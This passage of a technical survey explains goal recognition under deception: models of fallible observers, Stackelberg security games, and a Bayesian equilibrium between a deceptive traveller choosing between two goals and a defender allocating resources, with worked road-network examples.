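On the grid, trusting a deceptive gaze was worse than ignoring it. Allowing for deception removed this disadvantage and settled on the right goal sooner than using actions alone, but was hardly more accurate. In Ticket to Ride, gaze helped a great deal. Le and colleagues explain that players can easily memorise one square on a small grid, but have to keep looking at a map of North America to plan a railway. Gaze is therefore most useful when the deceiver cannot pursue its goal without looking. Adding the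 rationality measure, which can only flatten the probabilities, did not improve the model in either game.

### Modelling how observers are misled

A deceiver can also benefit from a better model of the observer. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) try to predict which goal a fallible, human-like observer will think an agent has, whether or not it is the real one. They add three human limitations to the cost-based method.

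The first is confirmation bias. After each observation, the observer's new probabilities become its priors for the next, so that:

new probability ∝ previous probability × e^(−β × cost difference)

β is 1 if the latest step is on an optimal path to the goal that the observer already favours, and lower otherwise. Since each cost difference covers the whole remembered path, this method counts the early steps repeatedly. This is a plausible way to represent someone who clings to a first impression, though it would be an error in a recogniser meant to identify the true goal.

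In the 14-step walk on the street grid, the first seven steps all fit goal A, and by the end of them the observer is almost certain of A. When the agent turns east towards B, each step leads directly away from A and β drops to 0.14. This low β reduces the weight of only the new evidence, so it preserves the old belief instead of evening out the probabilities. When the agent arrives at B, the observer still gives A a probability above 0.999.

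Masters and colleagues report a similar result for an agent that zigzags between two decoys before reaching its real goal. The standard formula ends with the real goal as the most probable, at 0.49. The extended model gives the real goal a probability of 0.04 and one of the decoys 0.96.

The second limitation is attention. If several things happen at once, the observer notices only one, and favours events that are conspicuous or fit a sensible plan. A deceiver can therefore stage a plausible distraction while it pursues its real goal. The third limitation is memory, which fades until the observer forgets old events altogether. An observer that has forgotten where the agent began will calculate the cost differences from the wrong starting point.

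A follow-up with the same main title, by Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021), draws on stage magic. Magicians fool audiences who know a trick is coming, so expecting deception is not enough to prevent it. The paper applies the model to a game in which one player lays coloured tokens to connect two points and the other tries to guess which points. After two turns, the standard method ranks the correct pair highest by a narrow margin, at 0.21, while the extended model ranks a false pair highest, at 0.30.

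These are illustrative calculations, and Masters and colleagues had not yet tested the model in a formal experiment, though they cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which people ruled out goals too quickly and then stuck with their choice for too long. The model probably exaggerates this stubbornness, since few people would still believe that a convoy was bound for A after watching it park at B.

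### When the deceiver changes its habits

All of these models assume that people behave in certain ways, and a deceiver has good reason to behave differently. Suppose the person who always walks to the store through the park learns that someone is watching. They can go east first without making the trip longer, and the observer will conclude that they are going to work. An observer that assumed only efficiency would have remained undecided, so knowing the habit makes the observer easier to fool. Elhadad and colleagues did not test GRAIL on agents that change their behaviour in this way.

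The gaze model has a similar weakness. It discounts long stares because deceivers tend to stare at decoys, so a player who knew this could stare at the real goal instead. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the model depends on fixed thresholds and note that most players changed their gaze only once they were familiar with the task.

Even without deception, a wrong model of how an agent plans can make its goal harder to recognise. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Three-quarters of the way through, their observer ranked the right word first 87% of the time when its model matched how the agent estimated its distance from the goal, but only 43% of the time when the agent used a cruder estimate than the model assumed. They attribute part of the drop to the agent's more random behaviour, which was harder to interpret. In the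 maze, the observer was right 73% of the time with agents that matched its model exactly, but only 53% of the time with agents that gave up planning much sooner than it assumed. It was right 79% of the time with human players, but they were not trying to hide their goals.

An observer could also learn from examples of deception, so that its policy for B included feints towards A, as long as it found out afterwards what each deceiver really wanted. An observer facing a new opponent may not have such examples. It could retrain after each encounter, but the deceiver can change its behaviour again.

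## Security games in which the defender must recognise the target

Treating the encounter as a game lets an observer plan for a deceiver that adapts. Ang, Chan and colleagues (2017) give the basic argument in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*. If a defender strengthens whichever target it thinks an attacker is heading for, the attacker is worse off when its target is recognised, so it has a reason to consider what the defender will infer from its route. The shortest path may expose its target early, but a very long path gives the defender time to strengthen every target. The defender therefore has to work out which routes would benefit the attacker, given how the defender will respond to them.

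### Guarding targets without watching the attacker

Game theorists had already studied how to guard targets extensively, mostly using the Stackelberg security game. In this game, a defender has too few guards to cover all its targets. It commits to a randomised defence, like the harbour police with their random patrols. The attacker learns the probability that each target is guarded, but not where the guards will be on a given day. It then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

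*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two systems that security forces have used. ARMOR helped police at Los Angeles International Airport place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and IRIS assigned US air marshals to flights.

Suppose a defender has one guard for two warehouses. An attacker gains 6 by robbing warehouse 1 or 3 by robbing warehouse 2, but gains nothing if the guard is there. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

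| Probability that the guard is at warehouse 1 | Attacker's expected gain at warehouse 1 | Attacker's expected gain at warehouse 2 | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best commitment is to guard warehouse 1 two-thirds of the time. Any other probability makes one of the warehouses worth more than 2 to the attacker.

If the attacker cannot study the defence, both sides in effect choose at the same time. In equilibrium, the guard still spends two-thirds of the time at warehouse 1, the attacker picks that warehouse one-third of the time, and the expected loss is again 2. The results match because committing first and moving simultaneously give the same answer in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

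Committing first and moving simultaneously can lead to different answers when the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example that fits an air marshal who covers flights in pairs, flying out and back. The attacker is interested only in the two flights of the first pair, and the defender would much rather it attacked flight 1 than flight 2. If the defender commits to covering that pair only half the time, flight 1 is still just attractive enough for the attacker to choose, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. If both move simultaneously, the defender has no reason to leave the pair uncovered, so the attacker prefers flight 2 and the defender's payoff is −2.

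This gap exists because the marshal must cover both flights or neither. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of it, every optimal commitment is also an equilibrium strategy for simultaneous play. The defender can then use the optimal commitment without knowing whether the attacker has studied the defence. The airport game meets this condition because each guard covers one target at a time.

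None of this involves goal recognition. The attacker chooses its target after learning about the defence, and the defender never sees it approach. The same is true of *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), in which a defender decides where in a network to look for intruders, and an attacker who knows those locations plans the route most likely to avoid detection. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that when the defender has to learn attackers' preferences from their behaviour, an attacker can deceive it by imitating one with different preferences.

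### Choosing a target to protect at every step

Ang and colleagues include the attacker's approach to the target in the game. The attacker travels across a graph from a known starting point to one of several targets. The target is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the attacker learns which one it is. At each step, the attacker moves to a neighbouring location while the defender chooses one target to protect. The defender sees where the attacker is, but the attacker does not see which target the defender is protecting. The game ends when the attacker reaches its target.

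The game is zero-sum, and the defender's total payoff is:

payoff = d × (number of steps) + q × (number of steps spent protecting the real target) − u

Here d is the attacker's penalty for each step it takes, q is the defender's reward for each step on which it protects the right target, and u is the target's value to the attacker.

Both sides move simultaneously at each step, so this is not a Stackelberg game. Ang and colleagues look for the defender's max-min strategy, the randomised strategy with the highest expected payoff against an attacker who responds as well as possible. Because the game is zero-sum, the defender would lose nothing by announcing this strategy in advance.

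A full strategy would specify what to do after every possible sequence of moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. Ang and colleagues therefore consider only stationary strategies, in which the defender's choice depends on the attacker's current location and not on how it got there. For an attacker with a given target, the cost of a step is then:

cost of a step = d + q × (probability that the defender protects this target when the attacker is at this location)

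The attacker takes the route with the lowest total cost. The defender sets its probabilities at each location to maximise this lowest cost, averaged over the possible targets. The defender's problem is a linear program whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

*Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2025) includes a road network small enough to solve by hand. It has two equally likely targets, each with its own direct road from the start, three blocks long. The attacker can also take a shared road for two blocks to a junction, then go two more blocks to either target.

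Suppose each block is one step, q is 1, and d and u are 0. At the start, on the shared road and at the junction, the defender cannot tell which target the attacker is heading for, so it protects each with probability 1/2. Anywhere else it knows the target. A direct road has one ambiguous step and two exposed steps, for a total cost of 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. The route through the junction has three ambiguous steps and one exposed step, which also costs 2.5. If d is above zero, the direct road has the lower cost, so the attacker takes it instead of hiding its target for longer. In this example, a detour is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than two ambiguous steps for each exposed step it removes.

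Restricting the defender to stationary strategies may lower its payoff. If only attackers bound for the second target ever double back past the start, a defender could identify them by remembering the route, which a stationary defender cannot do. Ang and colleagues argue that the current location contains much of the relevant information, but they leave open whether some stationary strategy is always optimal. They prove that an attacker facing a stationary defender gains nothing by using a more complicated strategy. The defender can therefore guarantee the average payoff given by the linear program, provided that the prior is correct.

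The payoff counts the steps on which the defender protected the right target, even if the defender switches to another just before the attacker arrives. This suits a defence that builds up gradually, such as reinforcing a wall, but not one where a guard must be present at the moment of attack.

### Blocking routes before the attacker sets out

Recognition is difficult when many routes suit more than one target. In a small grid example from Ang and colleagues, an agent can take all four steps of a shortest path to one goal without revealing which of two goals it wants. Blocking three moves limits the agent to at most two such steps. The calculation applies only to agents that take shortest paths, which a strategic attacker need not do.

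In their second model, the defender can therefore block up to K edges of the graph before the recognition game begins, and judges each set of blocks by the payoff it expects in that game. In one version the attacker cannot use a blocked edge, and in another it can cross one but incurs a penalty. The defender chooses the blocks first and the attacker plans its route on the altered graph, so the opening stage is ordered like a Stackelberg game. In the later steps, both players move simultaneously, as before.

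The number of possible sets of blocks grows exponentially with K, so Ang and colleagues add the choice of blocks to the linear program as yes-or-no variables instead of testing every set. This finds the best set, although it can still take exponential time. Their faster method solves the game, blocks the edge that attackers are most likely to use, then solves the game again before choosing the next edge. Choosing all K edges at once from the first solution worked much worse, because attackers change their routes after each block.

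In one example with two equally likely targets, q was 10, d and u were 0, and the defender could put a penalty of 10 on three edges.

| Method | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No penalised edges | 30.0 |
| One edge at a time | 40.0 |
| Best set of edges | 43.3 |

The increase is not purely a gain in recognition. Since the game is zero-sum, the defender also collects any penalties that the attacker pays.

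Further tests averaged results over 1,000 random grids. On 6-by-6 grids, the exact method's running time rose exponentially with the number of targets, while the faster method's rose slowly and its payoffs stayed close to the best possible. Both were much slower on larger grids, and as the number of blocked edges grew, the faster method came to take longer than the exact one. These tests compare ways of solving the game and don't measure how much better the resulting defender does than an ordinary cost-based recogniser facing the same attackers.

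### Deciding early or deciding correctly

Ang and colleagues' defender can change its decision at every step without penalty. Bernardini and colleagues study defenders that must make one irrevocable decision, such as an army that has to move troops from a base to a threatened site. If the defender decides early, it may choose the wrong target, and if it waits for more evidence, its forces may arrive too late. Bernardini and colleagues call this time-sensitive goal recognition.

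They represent the time pressure by a protection probability, which depends on how far the attacker still has to travel when the defender decides. The defender's payoff is this probability if it picks the right target and zero otherwise. The game is again zero-sum.

Chance again picks the attacker's target from a known prior. The attacker's strategy assigns each possible target a path from a set that both players know. The defender's strategy specifies when to stop watching and which target to protect. The defender must make this decision exactly once on every path, and cannot treat two paths differently until they diverge. Unlike Ang and colleagues' stationary defender, this one can use the attacker's whole route so far.

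Both sides choose their complete strategies before the attacker sets out, and neither sees the other's choice. The game is therefore simultaneous rather than Stackelberg, even though the defender decides after some of the attacker's moves. Bernardini and colleagues solve for a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game also gives the defender the best strategy to commit to.

The worked example is a network of direct roads and a shared junction. In one version, the protection probability is the attacker's remaining distance divided by four. The table gives the defender's expected payoff from several policies.

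| Defender's policy | Attacker takes the direct road | Attacker goes through the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at the start | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Decide one block along a direct road, or guess at the junction | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Wait until the target is certain | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Guess at the start two-thirds of the time, otherwise wait | 0.417 | 0.417 |

A defender that always waits for certainty is guaranteed only 0.25, because attackers will go through the junction. Guessing before the attacker moves guarantees 0.375. In equilibrium, the defender mixes the two strategies, which raises the guarantee to 0.417, and the attacker takes the direct road two-thirds of the time and the junction route one-third. Watching the attacker therefore helps only if the defender often acts before it has seen anything.

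In a second version, protection is certain if the attacker is at least three blocks from the target, and otherwise its probability is the remaining distance in blocks divided by three. A correct guess at the start always succeeds, so guessing protects the target with probability 0.5 whichever road the attacker takes. In equilibrium the defender always guesses immediately and gains nothing from recognition, because the attacker goes through the junction at least half the time, often enough that waiting would not improve the defender's chances.

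In this version, the defender can even protect the same target every time without lowering its average payoff, but only because chance has fixed the attacker's target. In the Stackelberg security game, an attacker that learned of such a policy would attack the other target. Both recognition games are better models of an attacker already committed to a target than of one that will strike wherever the defence is weakest.

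On larger maps, Bernardini and colleagues compute the equilibrium by fictitious play. In each of many simulated rounds, both players choose the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. In zero-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium. The attacker's best reply is fairly easy to find, because the attacker can pick the best path to each target separately.

The defender's reply is an optimal stopping problem, which the algorithm solves by working backwards from the ends of the paths. At each point it compares the expected payoff from deciding now with the expected payoff from watching for one more move. In the first version of the example, when the attacker plays its equilibrium strategy, deciding at the start yields (2/3 × 0.375) + (1/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.417. Waiting yields the same amount, (2/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 0.25), so the defender is willing to randomise between the two.

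They tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid and a 256-by-256 map of part of Shanghai, with two to five targets and up to 1,000 paths to each. For each map and number of targets, they ran 200 problems with random starting points and targets. They compared the equilibrium policy with two others. One chose at the start to protect the furthest target, and the other waited until the attacker had come within half the original distance of some target, then protected that one. The equilibrium policy gave the defender a higher payoff than either, especially when there were many targets.

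In theory, an exact equilibrium policy cannot do worse than a fixed rule if the attacker plays its own equilibrium strategy or finds the best reply to each policy. The comparison is useful because it shows that simple rules do significantly worse and that computing the equilibrium policy is feasible on realistic maps. Bernardini and colleagues did not compare their defender with standard recognisers because they considered the frameworks too different, since a standard recogniser outputs probabilities and has no rule for when to act.

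Their defender also sees every move, protects a single target and treats all targets as equally important. They suggest relaxing each of these assumptions in future work. If the attacker keeps to the listed paths and the prior is right, its mistakes cannot push the defender's average payoff below the equilibrium value, though the defender may miss opportunities to exploit them.

### Models in which one side commits first

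Some recent models do have a leader and a follower, and either side can lead. In Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, the deceiver leads. An attacker crosses a grid towards a goal that the defender already knows. The attacker hides its internal map, which is detailed in some regions and coarse in others. Within a coarse region, the attacker must use the same probabilities of moving up, down, left or right in every cell, so it has trouble getting around obstacles there.

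The defender watches the first part of the attacker's journey, infers which map the attacker is using, and places one barrier where that map is weakest. The attacker commits to a randomised strategy for each possible map, and the defender responds optimally to those strategies and to the path it has seen. This is a true Stackelberg game, but the attacker leads and the defender follows, which reverses their usual roles.

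Guan and colleagues find that the attacker randomises its path to draw the barrier to a place where it hinders the attacker less. For example, an attacker with a detailed map of one area may move clumsily there, as if its map were coarse. It does so only when it gains more from the better barrier placement than it loses in efficiency. Their method could in principle apply to hidden goals, and the calculation would be easier because it would not need the restriction on movement within each region, which turns a linear program into a harder, bilinear one.

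In *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025), the observer leads by moving first along a path, and a follower then tracks a scaled version of that path. The scale factor is the follower's hidden intent, which the observer estimates from the follower's response. It can be any number, so the observer needs neither a list of candidates nor a prior. The observer chooses a path that serves its own task and also makes the follower's response informative.

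This model has a Stackelberg order of play, but the follower is only partly strategic. It knows that an adversary may be present and randomises its actions to obscure its intent, but it doesn't know that the observer designed the path to expose it. The randomisation doesn't conceal anything, because Hu and colleagues work in continuous time, where the random variations average out and leave the follower's trajectory unchanged. A follower that understood the observer's purpose might change its average course instead, but their model doesn't allow for this.

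## Equilibrium between a deceptive traveller and a strategic observer

Ang and colleagues' defender ignores the route the attacker has taken, and Bernardini and colleagues' defender can act only once. Rostobaya and colleagues criticised earlier work for treating deception as a one-sided optimisation. Their defender acts at every step and can use everything it has seen. For two candidate goals, they found equilibrium strategies for both sides, and the defender's strategy is simple enough to apply by hand.

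### The game

The attacker travels across a graph in which every edge has a length. Before it sets out, its real goal is drawn at random from two candidates according to a prior that both sides know, but only the attacker learns the result. A denotes the more likely goal and B the other.

At each step, the attacker moves along an edge, and the defender sees the move and then assigns resources to one of the two goals. An edge of length 4 takes 4 units of time to cross and gives the defender 4 units of resources. The defender assigns all 4 to the same goal and cannot move them later.

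The attacker's cost is the amount of resources at its real goal when it arrives. Resources at the decoy do not affect this cost. The attacker minimises the average cost and the defender maximises it, so the game is zero-sum.

If the attacker visits the decoy and leaves, the defender knows the real goal. From then on, the attacker's best choice is to take the shortest path to the real goal, and the defender's is to assign everything there. The game therefore ends when the attacker reaches either goal. If it reaches the decoy first, its cost increases by the distance from the decoy to the real goal.

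If the defender knew the real goal from the start, it would assign all its resources to that goal, and the attacker would take the shortest path there. The cost would then be the length of that path, which is the benchmark for measuring the gain from deception.

The payoff matches the special case of Ang and colleagues' model in which the defender earns 1 for each step it spends protecting the right target and nothing else counts. The order of play differs because their defender must choose before seeing where the attacker moves.

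A small road network illustrates the game. A road of length 2 runs from the start to a fork. From the fork, a direct road of length 5 leads to each of the two goals, A and B, and a shared road of length 4 leads to a junction. From the junction, a road of length 2 leads to each goal. All the roads are two-way, and the priors are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The shortest route to either goal has length 7, and the route through the junction has length 8.

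### What counts as an equilibrium

Rostobaya and colleagues use a stricter concept than the Nash equilibrium, the perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium (PBNE), which also covers what the defender does and believes along the way. It has three requirements:

- The attacker cannot lower its average cost by changing its strategy.
- At every step, the defender's choice maximises its expected payoff, given its current belief about the goal.
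- The defender's beliefs follow from the prior and the attacker's strategy by Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule can't determine the defender's beliefs after a move that no attacker would make in equilibrium, because it would require dividing zero by zero. Rostobaya and colleagues use the "weak" version of PBNE, which allows the defender to hold any beliefs after such a move.

These requirements are circular, because the defender's beliefs and the attacker's strategy depend on each other. Standard methods work backwards and forwards through the tree of possible histories until the strategies and beliefs are consistent. Here the attacker can wander indefinitely, so the tree is infinite.

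Rostobaya and colleagues avoid the game tree by starting with a simple rule for the defender and finding the attacker's best replies to it. When the attacker's goal is A, it has many equally good replies, and the researchers choose one to which the defender's rule is also a best reply.

### The defender's rule

The defender keeps track of one number, the closest distance to A that the attacker has reached so far. After each move it assigns that step's resources to A with this probability, and otherwise to B:

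probability of A = (previous closest distance − new closest distance) / length of the step

The numerator is the attacker's new progress towards A. It is zero if the attacker moves away from A or only recovers ground it had already gained. It cannot exceed the length of the step, so the fraction is always between 0 and 1.

The table applies the rule to the road network.

| Move | Closest distance to A, before and after | Probability of assigning to A | Expected resources for A | Expected resources for B |
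|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to fork | 7, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fork to A | 5, 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Fork to B | 5, 4 | 1/5 | 1 | 4 |
| Fork to junction | 5, 2 | 3/4 | 3 | 1 |
| Junction to A | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Junction to B | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An attacker bound for A has a total cost of 7 on either route, 2 + 5 on the direct road and 2 + 3 + 2 through the junction. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that no strategy can reduce the attacker's average cost below its shortest distance to A. They omit the details of the proof, but the result follows from adding up the steps.

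On each step, the expected resources for A are the probability multiplied by the step's length, which equals the new progress. Over the whole journey, these amounts add up to the closest distance at the start, which is the shortest distance from the start to A, minus the closest distance at the end. If the attacker finishes at A, the closest distance at the end is zero, so the total is the shortest distance whatever route the attacker took.

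An attacker bound for A could also visit B first. The steps then add up to the shortest distance minus the closest distance reached, and the total also includes the distance from B to A. Since the attacker visited B, that distance is at least the closest distance reached, so the total again cannot fall below the shortest distance.

These costs are averages. On a single journey through the junction, an attacker bound for A has a cost of 8 if the defender assigns the shared road's resources to A, which happens three times in four, and 4 if the defender assigns them to B.

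The rule also works as a hedge, because the defender puts at least some of its expected resources into B whenever the attacker isn't making full progress towards A. On a grid where every step has length 1, the closest distance either falls by 1 or stays the same, so the probability is always 1 or 0. The defender then hedges by switching between the goals over time instead of randomising.

The defender applies this rule without using its beliefs, so it doesn't have to know the attacker's strategy. It needs only a map, a clear view of the attacker, and knowledge of which goal is more likely. If the attacker plays badly, the defender's average payoff is at least as high as in equilibrium.

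### The path to the less likely goal

An attacker bound for B pays for whatever the defender does not assign to A. Its expected cost on each step is the step's length minus the new progress towards A. For a path that ends at B, these costs add up to:

cost = length of the path − shortest distance from start to A + closest distance to A along the path

This attacker wants a short path but also wants to get close to A, because each bit of new progress towards A draws resources away from B. Looping back to a place it has already visited never helps, since the loop adds at least as much length as progress. Rostobaya and colleagues therefore need to compare only paths that visit no place twice, and they choose one that best balances these two aims.

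The cost formula also gives a quick way to find this path. Suppose the attacker travels to some place M, its closest point to A, and then turns towards B. Its lowest possible cost is:

cost = (start to M) + (M to A) + (M to B) − (start to A)

Only the first three distances depend on M, so the best turning point is the place where the distances from the start and to both goals have the lowest sum. In the road network, the sums are 14 for the start, 12 for the fork, 11 for either goal and 10 for the junction. The attacker should therefore turn at the junction, where its cost is 10 − 7 = 3. The route that takes the direct road from the fork to B is shorter, but its cost is 4.

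Rostobaya and colleagues divide the path to B into three phases, according to how the defender responds:

- In phase I, every step makes full progress towards A, and the defender assigns everything to A.
- Phase II begins with the first step on which the defender might assign resources to B, and lasts until the last step on which it might assign them to A.
- In phase III, the attacker makes no more progress towards A, and the defender assigns everything to B.

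The path through the junction has all three phases, with one road in each. On other maps, one or two phases may be missing.

### Holding the defender's belief at one half

So far, we know only that the defender's rule guarantees a certain payoff. For an equilibrium, it must also be the defender's best choice at each step. On the shared road, the defender assigns resources to A with probability 3/4. This makes sense only if the defender considers the two goals equally likely, since otherwise it should assign everything to the likelier one. But the prior for A is 0.6, so the probability the defender gives to A must fall to 0.5 by the time the attacker enters the shared road.

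An attacker bound for B always follows the path just described, so it cannot adjust the belief. An attacker bound for A can, because it pays the same on many different routes. Rostobaya and colleagues have it choose at random between two. On the first, it leaves the shared path at the end of phase I and takes the shortest path to A. On the second, it stays on the shared path until the end of phase II, then takes the shortest path to A. The odds are:

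probability of staying to the end of phase II = prior of B / prior of A

With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, this is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and the attacker leaves after phase I with probability 1/3. (The sentence that introduces this formula in the paper gives the two probabilities in reverse order, but the formula and the paper's own example agree with the figures here.)

Bayes' rule confirms the result. The probability that the attacker is bound for A and stays on the shared path is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and the probability that it is bound for B and stays is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. An attacker on the shared path is therefore equally likely to be heading for either goal. If an attacker bound for A stayed on the shared path with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, the probability that an attacker seen there was heading for A would fall to 1/3, and the defender would assign everything to B.

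| Phase | Road | Belief in A | Probability of assigning to A | Cost to an attacker bound for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Start to fork | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| II | Fork to junction | 0.5 | 3/4 | 1 |
| III | Junction to B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the attacker turns off towards A, at the fork or at the junction, the belief in A jumps to 1.

An attacker bound for A has no reason of its own to prefer these odds, because both routes cost it 7. The odds matter because the defender would respond differently to others. If attackers bound for A always used the shared road, the defender would still believe with probability 0.6 that an attacker on it was bound for A, and would assign all the road's resources there. The shared road would then cost those attackers 8, more than the direct road. If they never used the shared road, the defender would know that anyone on it was bound for B and would assign everything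 to B from the fork onwards. The cost to attackers bound for B would then rise from 3 to 6.

The defender's probability must also be exactly 3/4, because attackers bound for A would avoid the shared road if it were higher and would all take it if it were lower.

Rostobaya and colleagues use the same priors on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, where the shortest path to A has 15 steps. An attacker bound for A again leaves after phase I with probability 1/3 and stays to the end of phase II with probability 2/3. Its average cost is 15. The average over both goals is 11.4, so an attacker bound for B has an average cost of 6.

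As long as A remains the likelier goal, changing the prior changes the probability of taking each path but leaves the paths themselves the same. With priors of 0.7 and 0.3, an attacker heading for A stays to the end of phase II with probability 3/7. With equal priors, it always stays, and either goal can be labelled A.

### Why neither side can do better

The attacker's side of the proof is complete. An attacker bound for A has a cost equal to the shortest distance to A, the lowest possible against this defender. An attacker bound for B takes the path with the lowest cost. The attacker can see where the resources go, but watching them doesn't help, because the defender's future choices depend only on the attacker's route.

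The defender's optimal strategy is greedy, meaning that it chooses whatever is best for the current step without considering later ones. Greedy play is often a mistake in games that unfold over time, but it is optimal here because the defender's choice has no effect on later steps. The choice doesn't move the attacker or reveal anything about the goal. The attacker's equilibrium strategy also doesn't depend on the defender's past choices, so the defender cannot steer the attacker towards a particular route.

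The observer can therefore treat each step as a separate problem. Assigning a step's resources to a goal yields the step's length multiplied by the probability that the goal is real. The best choice is the more likely goal, and if the two are equally likely, any choice is equally good.

The defender's rule passes this test at every point on the attacker's equilibrium paths. In phase I, the defender's belief that the goal is A equals the prior, which is at least one half, and the defender assigns everything to A. In phase II, the goals are equally likely, so the defender loses nothing by randomising with the probabilities in its rule. In phase III, the defender knows the goal is B and assigns everything to B.

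Once the attacker turns off towards A, the defender knows the goal is A, so its rule must assign everything to A. The rule does so because phases I and II both end at the attacker's closest point to A so far, and every step along a shortest path from there to A is full new progress.

The attacker could also make a move that its equilibrium strategy never uses, such as taking the direct road from the fork to B. The defender's belief is then undefined, but the defender still follows its rule and assigns the resources to A with probability 1/5. An attacker bound for B that made this move would have a loss of 4 instead of 3.

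Not every Bayesian game has a PBNE, but Rostobaya and colleagues prove by construction that this one does on any graph, for any starting point and any pair of goals, provided the attacker can reach both goals from every place. The proof also gives a practical method for finding an equilibrium, since the main work is finding the path to B. Other equilibria may exist, but they all give the same average cost because the game is zero-sum.

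### When deception pays

To compare maps, Rostobaya and colleagues define the value of information as the share of its full-information payoff that the defender loses by not knowing the goal:

value of information = (full-information cost − equilibrium cost) / full-information cost

Both costs are averages over the two goals, weighted by the priors. In the road network, the full-information cost is 7, because both goals are a distance of 7 from the start. The equilibrium cost is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4. The value of information is (7 − 5.4)/7, or about 0.23.

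All of this gain comes when the real goal is B. An attacker bound for A does exactly as well as it would if the defender knew its goal, even though it takes a detour two-thirds of the time. Its detours make attackers bound for B harder to identify. The value of information therefore shrinks as B becomes less likely. In the road network, it falls from 0.29 with equal priors to 0.06 when the prior of B is 0.1.

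Four of the paper's examples, all with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, show how much depends on the map:

| Phases on the path to B | What the attacker does | Effect on the value of information |
|---|---|---|
| I, II and III | Keeps its goal ambiguous at first by following a shared path | Above zero |
| III only | Takes the shortest path to its real goal | Zero |
| I and III | Shares a path that leads directly towards A, then separates | Lower, because of phase III |
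| I only | Reaches B while still on a shortest path to A | Higher |

The first two examples differ in where the attacker starts. In the second, no shared path benefits the attacker enough to justify the extra distance, so it goes straight to its goal. This always happens when the attacker starts on a shortest path between the two goals, since any step towards one goal takes it further from the other.

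The last example is the worst for the defender. If B lies on the way to A, an attacker bound for B looks exactly like one bound for A until it stops. The defender assigns all its resources to A, so the attacker finds none at B.

The street grid from the first section has phases I and III. With a prior of 0.6 for A, an attacker bound for B walks five blocks north while the defender assigns everything to A, then five blocks east while the defender assigns everything to B. The attacker's loss is 5 instead of 10, so the value of information is 0.4 × 5/10 = 0.2. An attacker bound for A walks north and then west. Neither player needs to randomise. The defender's belief in A stays at 0.6 until the turn, so deception in this game doesn't always mean making the goals equally likely.

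Rostobaya and colleagues also computed equilibria on random 20-by-20 grids with obstacles covering up to 40% of the cells, using 200 grids at each obstacle density. As the density rose, the average value of information fell, but it varied more from grid to grid. Some obstacles force the paths to both goals through the same corridor, which lengthens phases I and II. Others force the paths to separate early, which leaves the attacker exposed for longer. On these grids, the equilibrium paths also served the attacker better than exaggeration or ambiguity designed for a naive observer.

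### What the result depends on

The defender's rule works because there are only two goals. Whatever the defender does not assign to A goes to B, so a single probability determines the whole decision. With a third goal, the defender would also have to decide how to divide the remainder, which the rule does not cover. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) handles more goals in a related game. A real goal missing from the defender's list would receive nothing.

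The two sides also need to agree on the prior, but the attacker needs the exact ratio to set its odds, while the defender needs to know only which goal is more likely. A defender that believed the priors were 0.9 and 0.1 when they were 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore lose nothing.

Getting the order of the goals wrong reduces the defender's payoff more. On the street grid, a defender that correctly treats A as the likelier goal gets an average payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If it mistakenly applies the rule to B and the attacker knows this, the defender gets 5 when the attacker is heading for A and 10 when it is heading for B, so the defender's average falls to 7.

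A defender that doesn't know the priors can instead protect itself against the worst case. *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of the Bayesian game, studies such a defender on an open grid. The "Mover" wants to collect bananas from one of two places, but the "Eater" doesn't know which. At each step, the Eater eats one banana from one place or half a banana from each. It maximises the smaller of the two amounts it could have eaten at the real goal by the end of the game.

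In the equilibrium, the Mover first makes all the moves that change its distance to both goals equally, then heads openly for its real goal. While the Mover's goal is unclear, the Eater tries to even out the two possible outcomes. Once the Mover makes a revealing move, the Eater eats from the place the Mover is approaching.

On the street grid, the Eater would eat half a banana from each place during each of the five steps north, then one per step from the real goal. It would consume 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 bananas from the real goal, whichever one that was. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the Bayesian rule averages 8, but it yields only 5 when the real goal is B. The cautious rule is the better choice for a defender that doubts its priors or cannot accept a weakly defended goal.

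The Bayesian rule also assumes that the defender sees every move. If the defender loses sight of the attacker for several steps, it has to assign resources without knowing how much progress the attacker is making, and may later find that the attacker has gained more ground than it can make up for in a single step. The outcome of each move must also be certain, so neither side has to allow for a wrong turn or a blocked road.

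Finally, only the attacker has a secret. Both sides see the same moves, so the attacker always knows what the defender believes. If the defender had a secret too, such as how many resources it could assign, each side would have to consider what its own actions revealed.

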